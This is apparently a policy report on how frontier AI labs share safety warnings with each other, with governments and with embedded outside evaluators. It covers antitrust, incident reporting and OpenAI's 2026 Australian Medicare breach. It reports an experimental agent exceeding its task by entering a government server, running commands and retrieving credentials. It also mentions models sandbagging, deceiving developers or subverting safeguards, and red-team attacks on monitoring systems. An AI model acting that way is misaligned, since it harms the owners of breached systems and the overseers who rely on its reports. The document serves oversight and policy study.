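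Labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, reply that it will, or decline to state its intentions. These letters often take months, and they don't bind the department or stop private suits. Just Security calls them too slow for urgent cooperation, which is true if a lab needs an answer about one conversation. But a standing channel needs approval only once, so the Forum could submit its rules before an urgent need arises and rely on the answer later.

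The agencies could also publish general guidance. They did this for cybersecurity in 2014, when they announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about threats. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) calls for similar clarity about antitrust, export controls, and when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government. Guidance would be quick and easy to update, but it would not bind private plaintiffs.

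The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research stronger protection. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. But the work must be done under a contract, and the act excludes many agreements about marketing or supplying a product. The act also covers bodies that set technical standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning such a body, which the act could help.

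Congress went further for cybersecurity in 2015 and exempted the sharing of threat information from antitrust law. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced a similar bill for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It covers six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, loss of human control and copying by China. The bill would let companies exchange information about these risks or agree to delay a model because of them. Before a delay, they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, but they would not need its approval.

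Under the bill, a company that relied on the exemption would have to prove it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Recipients would need internal controls to stop staff from using the information for anything else. The Justice Department could still ask a court to block an arrangement likely to make the risks worse. The bill deals only with antitrust law, so someone harmed by a model could still use a lab's warning as evidence that the lab knew about the problem.

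Officials have responded skeptically to the idea of an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want one while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

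Much of this opposition is about a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson spoke a week after Anthropic's chief executive had called for permission to coordinate one, and the Chamber had asked its experts about slowing the release of new capabilities. A channel for warnings needs much less than a slowdown does. It would be sensible for the agencies to issue guidance on sharing warnings now, and for Congress to consider the bill's protection for sharing separately from its protection for delays. Labs that agree to hold back their products could greatly help or greatly harm the public, and it is reasonable to want a regulator to decide which.

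### A warning sent on a Monday

The following example is invented. Six labs belong to a channel that has every part in the table.

- **9:00.** A tester at Lab A finds a way of phrasing questions that gets past the safeguards on its public model and produces dangerous help with biology.
- **10:30.** A colleague gets the same result. The trick doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Lab A's model, so rivals' models may be vulnerable too.
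- **11:00.** Lab A's contact checks the agreed definitions, which class this as urgent. She sends the other labs a description of the trick and the signs that someone is using it, but leaves out the model's answers. The lawyers approved this kind of message a year ago, so she doesn't need to ask them.
- **11:20.** The secretariat notices that Lab C has not confirmed receipt. Its contact is on a plane, so the secretariat rings the deputy.
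- **13:00.** Labs B and C reproduce the problem. Lab D can't, and explains which of its filters blocks the trick.
- **13:15.** Because more than one lab has confirmed the flaw, the secretariat rings senior executives at the affected labs and a named official at the national AI safety institute. Lab A's compliance staff separately check whether the law requires a formal report.
- **18:00.** Labs A, B and C have each added a similar filter. Each decided for itself whether to restrict its model in the meantime, so they made no agreement to limit output.

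Protecting all three models has taken nine hours. On Tuesday the contacts discuss whether anyone had already used the trick, and two weeks later they review how the channel worked.

Now suppose the channel has no named contacts and no legal protection. The tester makes the same discovery at 9:00, and at 11:00 the team asks Lab A's lawyers whether it may warn the other labs. The lawyers have no approved category for such a message. They worry that discussing model restrictions with five competitors could look like an agreement to limit output. They also worry that, if anyone is harmed, the message will prove that Lab A knew about the flaw on Monday. So they ask an outside law firm. Lab A's engineers build a filter for their own model by Tuesday evening.

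On Wednesday at 15:00 the law firm approves a message that doesn't describe the trick. The secretariat forwards it to each lab's general security address. Lab B receives hundreds of automated reports a day, and nobody opens this one until 9:00 on Thursday. Lab B asks for details, which Lab A's lawyers have to approve. It receives them at noon on Friday, along with the design of Lab A's filter, and protects its model by 17:00. At Lab C the message goes to someone who left in the spring. Lab C learns of the flaw the following week, when a user posts the trick online.

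Lab B's model was vulnerable for 104 hours after the discovery. Legal review took 79 of those hours, and the message sat unopened for another 18. The lab's engineers needed five hours to add the filter, as in the first version, so better engineers would have made very little difference. The figures are invented, and a real lab might get a faster answer from its lawyers or ignore them and call a friend.

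Even the faster channel protects only the labs that belong to it. The real Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, any start-ups or any Chinese companies. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, but a warning is of limited use for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't add a filter against the trick to copies that people already have.

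## What do frontier labs tell governments today?

Most of what governments know about unreleased AI models comes from labs that chose to share it. American and British officials test models under voluntary agreements, and incident-reporting laws cover a fairly narrow range of accidents. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026, the Australian government did not learn of it through either arrangement until September. The unusually full records of that case show quite precisely where the delays occurred.

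### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American AI safety institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Both companies also work with Britain's AI Security Institute. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested a new model from each company before its release. They published the results and warned that their time for testing had been limited.

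Testers need more access than an ordinary customer gets. When the British institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, the company gave it prototype safeguards, versions of its models that don't refuse dangerous requests, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for such requests.

Government tests have led labs to fix flaws. In July 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on its customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking agents could take over that computer and pose as the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards. Anthropic restructured its own safeguards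 after government testers found a general way around them. The labs wrote these accounts themselves and may have picked examples that ended well, but a company is unlikely to have invented a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' sessions.

Outsiders know much less about the terms. The American government announced the 2024 agreements without publishing their texts. It is not clear how many days testers get, whether a lab has to wait for their results, or what the testers may publish if the lab objects. The White House's evaluation framework is also secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell what American testers are looking for.

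A lab can also stop cooperating. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in Britain's rules. Cooperation is less voluntary in the United States, where the Commerce Department has already shown that it can force a lab to withdraw a model. Labs there have reason to think hard before turning government testers away.

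Testing before release also does little about models that a lab never means to release. The Australian breach involved one of those.

### What the law requires

Three laws matter most for frontier labs.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
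| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

A voluntary European code of practice defines "undue delay" by setting reporting deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm.

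The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, a lab must report a catastrophe, or a death or injury that results from stolen model weights or from losing control of a model. It must also report a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face hack, and California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU, but GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learned with other labs.

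The Australian breach would probably have fallen below California's threshold too. It fits the European category of cybersecurity breaches better, though it is debatable whether that category covers an experimental model with no customers. GovAI wants reporting laws to explicitly cover training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses.

None of the three laws requires a lab to tell a foreign government that an agent has entered that government's computers. OpenAI could have filed a complete report in Sacramento or Brussels, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare website, would still not have known unless an official passed the report on.

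### The Accord's deadlines

The White House has preferred pledges to laws. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

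By 31 December 2026, each company is due to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

A company could meet all these deadlines without telling the government about any incidents. It could also hire an auditor on 31 December and wait a year for the findings, since the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies also haven't said in the published deadlines who will see the findings. To become a channel to government, AI auditors would need a rule for reporting serious problems, as INPO's nuclear inspectors had.

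The task force gives the labs a regular counterpart in government, chaired by the director of national intelligence. One of its vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who had been very suspicious of the labs' request for an antitrust exemption. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time of the signing that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding. If it does, the auditors and internal teams that the labs set up this winter could matter more than they seem to now.

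As of early December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body, independent of government, that would write common technical safety standards for labs to apply. Independence would let its engineers revise a standard faster than a legislature could, and might protect their work from changes of government. But the body would lack a regulator as strong as the one behind INPO. Because its three founders are rivals, it would also have to persuade other labs, including Meta and SpaceX, that its standards were not written to suit the founders. Even if it succeeded, agreeing on how to test models would not by itself ensure that labs tell governments when a model has escaped.

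### An email to a public inbox

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

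*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's later account. The model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It did not get anyone's medical records. OpenAI's review also found less serious activity on three other Australian sites. On one of them, the model tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material it downloaded seems to have been public.

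At first it was unclear whether the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the website's archived code directed visitors to an address that needed no password, so the agent might just have followed instructions. OpenAI released a fuller statement three days later. Running commands and writing files on a government server goes well beyond following a link, though the website may still have made those actions easy.

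The sequence below comes mostly from emails and text messages that the government released in November, as summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The entry for 22 September and the warning to the signals agency come from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Dates are in Australian time.

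| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the national signals intelligence agency |
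| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

Albanese announced the breach at a press conference in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the delay in reporting utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor" (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September, and accepts that it should have handled its response better (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). A week later it sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman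 did not attend (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

### Where the 92 days went

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know about it either. The company found the breach only because the Hugging Face hack in July prompted it to look back through billions of training and evaluation runs. Until then it had nothing to report, so only better monitoring inside the lab would have helped, however good the channel to government was.

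OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, but now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

That was a poor reason to wait, because the flaw was on a live government server and anyone else who found it could have used it while OpenAI finished its investigation. The extra time also did not make the first account accurate. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A short notice in mid-August, marked as provisional, could hardly have been much less reliable, and Services Australia could have started fixing the flaw a month earlier.

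The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had written to an address for both companies and amateur bug-hunters, which staff checked once a day. Staff then had to confirm over a weekend that the report was genuine. Services Australia took twelve days to accept OpenAI's offer of a briefing and supporting evidence.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and had nothing suitable for an AI agent that broke in while looking for statistics about skin medicine. Officials weren't sure how new the incident was, so they were slow to see that it was more than a technical matter.

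Of the missing parts of a channel, a rule about when to send a first notice would have saved the most time. A named contact who could pass the news to senior officials would have saved most of the last nine days. If OpenAI had been obliged to send a short notice within 72 hours of recording the incident, to a duty officer who could reach the prime minister's office the same day, the news would have taken about 57 days instead of 92. About 54 of those 57 days would still have depended on how closely OpenAI watched its own models.

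Personal contact between leaders did not make up for the missing procedure. Marles met Altman in September, before the breach was public, and said Altman did not mention it. Altman may not have known, since his security team seems to have treated the breach as an ordinary bug report. A meeting between a minister and a chief executive is a poor way to pass on technical warnings unless someone has briefed the chief executive first.

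Once the news reached Canberra, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Two weeks passed between OpenAI's email and Albanese's press conference. Some of that time was justifiably spent on checking, but a lab might reasonably want to know in advance how long a government expects it to stay quiet.

### Would a legal duty make labs more candid?

The argument for relying on voluntary ties is that people disclose more when they aren't afraid of it being used against them. The testing agreements support this. OpenAI gave British testers unfinished safeguards and unrestricted models, which its lawyers probably would not have offered in response to a legal demand. The Medicare case partly supports it too. No reporting law obviously required OpenAI to search its old runs, and there is no sign that Australia had noticed the breach, so the company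 might well have got away with saying nothing. PM&C notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later revealed comparable incidents in other countries.

A badly designed reporting duty could discourage that kind of search. Suppose it costs a lab $1 million to search its old runs, and there is a 30% chance that they contain a reportable incident. If the penalty is $20 million however the incident comes to light, searching costs the lab $7 million on average. If the lab doesn't search, and outsiders discover only one hidden incident in ten, the expected penalty is $0.6 million, so the lab has a strong financial reason not to search.

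Now suppose that the law doesn't fine a lab that reports an incident promptly, but fines it $50 million for one that outsiders find first. Looking for incidents costs $1 million, and not looking costs $1.5 million on average, so the lab looks. These figures are invented, and a real lab would also care about its reputation. But the example suggests that a mandate can make labs more or less candid, depending on whether it punishes incidents or the failure to report them. GovAI similarly recommends a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements that would protect labs that report early and frankly.

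The opposing view is that labs will not volunteer anything that governments could use to constrain them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after an AI breaks out. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki is one example. Nobody can count the incidents that labs have kept to themselves, so the known disclosures may give too flattering a picture. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, the companies that agents broke into, and government testers, as well as from the labs.

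The weaker claim that labs disclose on their own schedule and in the form that suits them, while the people affected wait, holds up better than the strong form of this view. The strong form does not fit the Medicare case, because OpenAI did come forward, and Australia responded with an inquiry and plans for regulation. Labs also do not oppose every rule. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to adopt safety and security requirements and to strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before release. It also calls for "harmonized" rules, which could benefit the company by sparing it stricter ones in particular states.

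A law can fix that problem without forcing labs to share everything they tell a trusted tester. It can require a few basic facts by a fixed time, such as which systems an agent entered, when, and whether it could still get in. Sharing more detailed information would stay voluntary. Much of what a first notice would contain is also less sensitive than labs may fear, because a lab can report a security lapse without revealing how it trains its models. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that recent testing failures came from faulty test environments, and that companies could have prevented them by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. Thallam suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime.

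PM&C also recommends closer technical collaboration with labs, perhaps with staff exchanges, and asks the government to consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. In November the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the acceptance created no reporting duty and set no start date. Ministers plan to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that they want a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

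Other labs will be watching what those penalties are for. If Australia mainly punishes the break-in, the next lab to find something embarrassing in its records may conclude that OpenAI should never have sent the email. Penalties aimed mainly at the 29-day delay would give that lab a good reason to report promptly.

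## How far do frontier labs let outside researchers in?

Nobody could have found the Australian breach by using ChatGPT, because the agent ran on a model the public couldn't use. An outside researcher with access to OpenAI's training and evaluation records might have found it, and in 2026 frontier labs began to offer a few people that sort of access.

### Four degrees of access

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What stays hidden |
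|---|---|---|
| Public use | That a released model can do something dangerous | Unreleased models, and abilities that safeguards conceal |
| Early access to a model | What the model can do before release, sometimes without safeguards | How the lab trains, uses and monitors its models |
| Internals and training records | Whether a model misbehaved in training, and whether the lab's public account fits its own data | Anything the lab doesn't hand over |
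| A desk inside the company | How staff make decisions, and whether they follow the lab's rules | Anything staff won't discuss |

A member of the public can show that a model does something dangerous by getting it to do so once, but showing that it never would is much harder, and early access helps with that. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that before releasing GPT-5, the company gave outside testers checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and some of its own test results. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity could try the model with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's written reasoning, which may reveal that it is doing badly on a test on purpose.

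The sample contract terms in the same document required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential material included unreleased models, their outputs and the contract terms themselves, so a tester who found the terms too strict could not freely disclose them.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, thinks early access comes too late. It argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. A lab's staff may use a model long before its release, and the risk then depends partly on how well they monitor it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

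METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had deeper access since 2025. That October, it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies also shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

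METR's staff have also spent short periods inside the labs. According to METR, in early 2026 one employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

A longer stay lets evaluators follow up on whatever they find. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that a lab can protect its secrets better by hosting evaluators than by sending the secrets out. Attackers do target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

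### Six people at Anthropic

In a September 2026 essay that called on the industry to slow down, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that it cannot veto their reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

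METR's 5 November report is the best evidence so far of what these terms mean in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work, which began on 12 August. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

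METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In August, the company's public risk report described the speed-up from AI in its research as large but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version was less definite and called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. That is only trivially below two, but the public version sounded much more reassuring than the private one.

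METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it printed a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

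Anthropic's reason is credible, since a rival would want to know how the company speeds up its research. But readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions, much as they used to take Anthropic's, though METR's is more reliable because it has no model to sell.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access", a few days after Amodei's essay appeared or perhaps sooner. OpenAI then published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, announcing agreements for four organisations to work on different subjects.

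| | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
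| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Problems that show up inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' reasoning, selected tests and many records of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

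OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction looks more serious, because an internal model caused the Australian breach. If Transluce found another internal model doing the same thing, it would tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full, unredacted report, but it could not tell the public. The published terms do not mention a regulator. By contrast, the nuclear industry's inspectors at INPO told the federal regulator when they found serious problems at a plant.

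*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which are looser on redactions but make it awkward to use what employees say. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

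NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees are valuable because "they tell you what you're missing".

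OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for embedded assessment yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Even so, the six-week pilot is clearly less than Altman promised, and it falls far short of GovAI's recommendation of continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter.

It is still a large improvement on the contract terms OpenAI published a year earlier. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Transluce will also publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a lab can still refuse a request but has to expect people to ask why.

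### Who pays, and who can end it

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though both accept free computing. METR can afford this because donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. Smaller groups may have to take payment from the labs.

Anthropic will pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it might be reluctant to publish something that would frighten them.

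OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo expire automatically. OpenAI and Transluce plan to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

Labs can apparently dismiss their outside evaluators, which makes them unlike banks, who cannot dismiss their examiners. Both labs have pledged under the White House accord to use outside auditors or evaluators, but a lab could replace a troublesome evaluator with a more lenient one and still keep that pledge. That would probably bring bad publicity. METR's president testified to the US Senate in September 2026, so people would notice if Anthropic dismissed his staff.

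### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

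The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way people had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right, because that depends on what the messages said and what the policies allowed. OpenAI could have had a good reason to act if someone passed on secrets that METR did not need. It could also have used a vague policy to get rid of people who were too candid. Either way, the company and its staff disagreed about what an employee could tell an evaluator, and they found out about the disagreement only after the conversations had taken place.

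OpenAI's work with METR outlasted the jobs of people who had worked on safety at OpenAI. Less than two weeks later, METR published the results of the three-week exercise on OpenAI's monitoring, and in November it became one of the four embedded assessors. This is a good argument for written agreements between organisations. If evaluators depend on a few helpful employees, they can lose their best sources in one day, and those who remain may decide it is safer not to reply.

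OpenAI's list of approved employees partly deals with this, because people on the list know that the company permits the conversation. But the company chooses who is on the list, and the people most worried about a model may not be on it. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the November conditions unacceptable.

A lab would probably do better to list forbidden subjects, such as unreleased training methods, and let any employee discuss anything else that bears on safety. Staff could check the list before speaking, and the lab could still protect its most valuable secrets.

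### Would an evaluator risk its access?

An evaluator that embarrasses a lab may not be given access again, so it has a reason to soften its findings. It can do this without lying, by choosing milder words or leaving a doubtful result for the next evaluation.

If an evaluator even occasionally softens its findings, its clean reports become much less informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab has a serious safety problem, and its evaluator finds nine in ten such problems. If the evaluator always reports what it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem to about 2%. If it stays silent about half the problems it finds, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 12%.

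Defenders of embedded assessment point to assessors' right to publish, which METR has used. In May 2026 it reviewed the section on AI that speeds up AI research in an Anthropic risk report, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Its criticisms included the sample size and the questions in a survey that Anthropic had relied on. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access.

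This is encouraging, but METR's criticism was fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, because METR still agreed in November that the risk was low. Nobody has seen how a lab would treat an evaluator that said the lab's most profitable model was too dangerous to sell. Softened findings are also hard to count, because readers never see the original version.

Alongside money and access, social ties can also put pressure on outside evaluators, and refusing payment does not remove those ties. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. That standard would be hard to meet in a field where so few people have the skills.

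Using several evaluators should help. In the example, if two evaluators each keep quiet half the time and decide independently, clean reports from both would lower the chance of a problem to 7%. If they keep quiet in the same cases, because both are afraid of losing access to the same lab, the figure is about 11%, hardly better than with one evaluator. The evaluators also have to examine the same thing. OpenAI gave its four assessors mostly separate subjects, though METR and Apollo might both notice a model that misbehaved during training. Anthropic works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and is talking to others, but with different levels of access they may not be able to check each other's work.

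Common minimum terms would make it harder for a lab to shop around for a compliant evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. The standard also sets duties for evaluators, and Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is designed to meet one of them. The policy promises developers advance notice of serious security flaws while protecting Transluce's freedom to publish its research. AEF-1 is voluntary, so it can help only if enough evaluators refuse to work on worse terms.

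The law protects whistleblowers more than staff who talk to evaluators as part of their job. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so an employee who took the same concern to METR could not count on this protection. Lawmakers could add evaluators whom the lab has invited in. Staff would still need a clear rule from their employer for ordinary technical conversations in which nobody is reporting a danger.

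## When does a trusted channel do harm?

Close contact with a company lets outsiders see more, but it also gives them more to lose by annoying it. This applies to evaluators who need a lab's permission to come back, and to regulators, who may spend years working with the same engineers and later take jobs alongside them. It can lead to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. The best-documented recent case comes from aviation, an industry that is otherwise very good at sharing bad news.

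### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

The FAA must approve every new American airliner but has far too few engineers to check everything itself, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work. These employees stay on the company's payroll but are supposed to represent the FAA when they judge whether a design meets its rules. In 2013 the FAA delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before final approval, it had delegated 79 of 91.

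The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing added software called MCAS to correct their effect on the aircraft's stability. MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots, and Boeing let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

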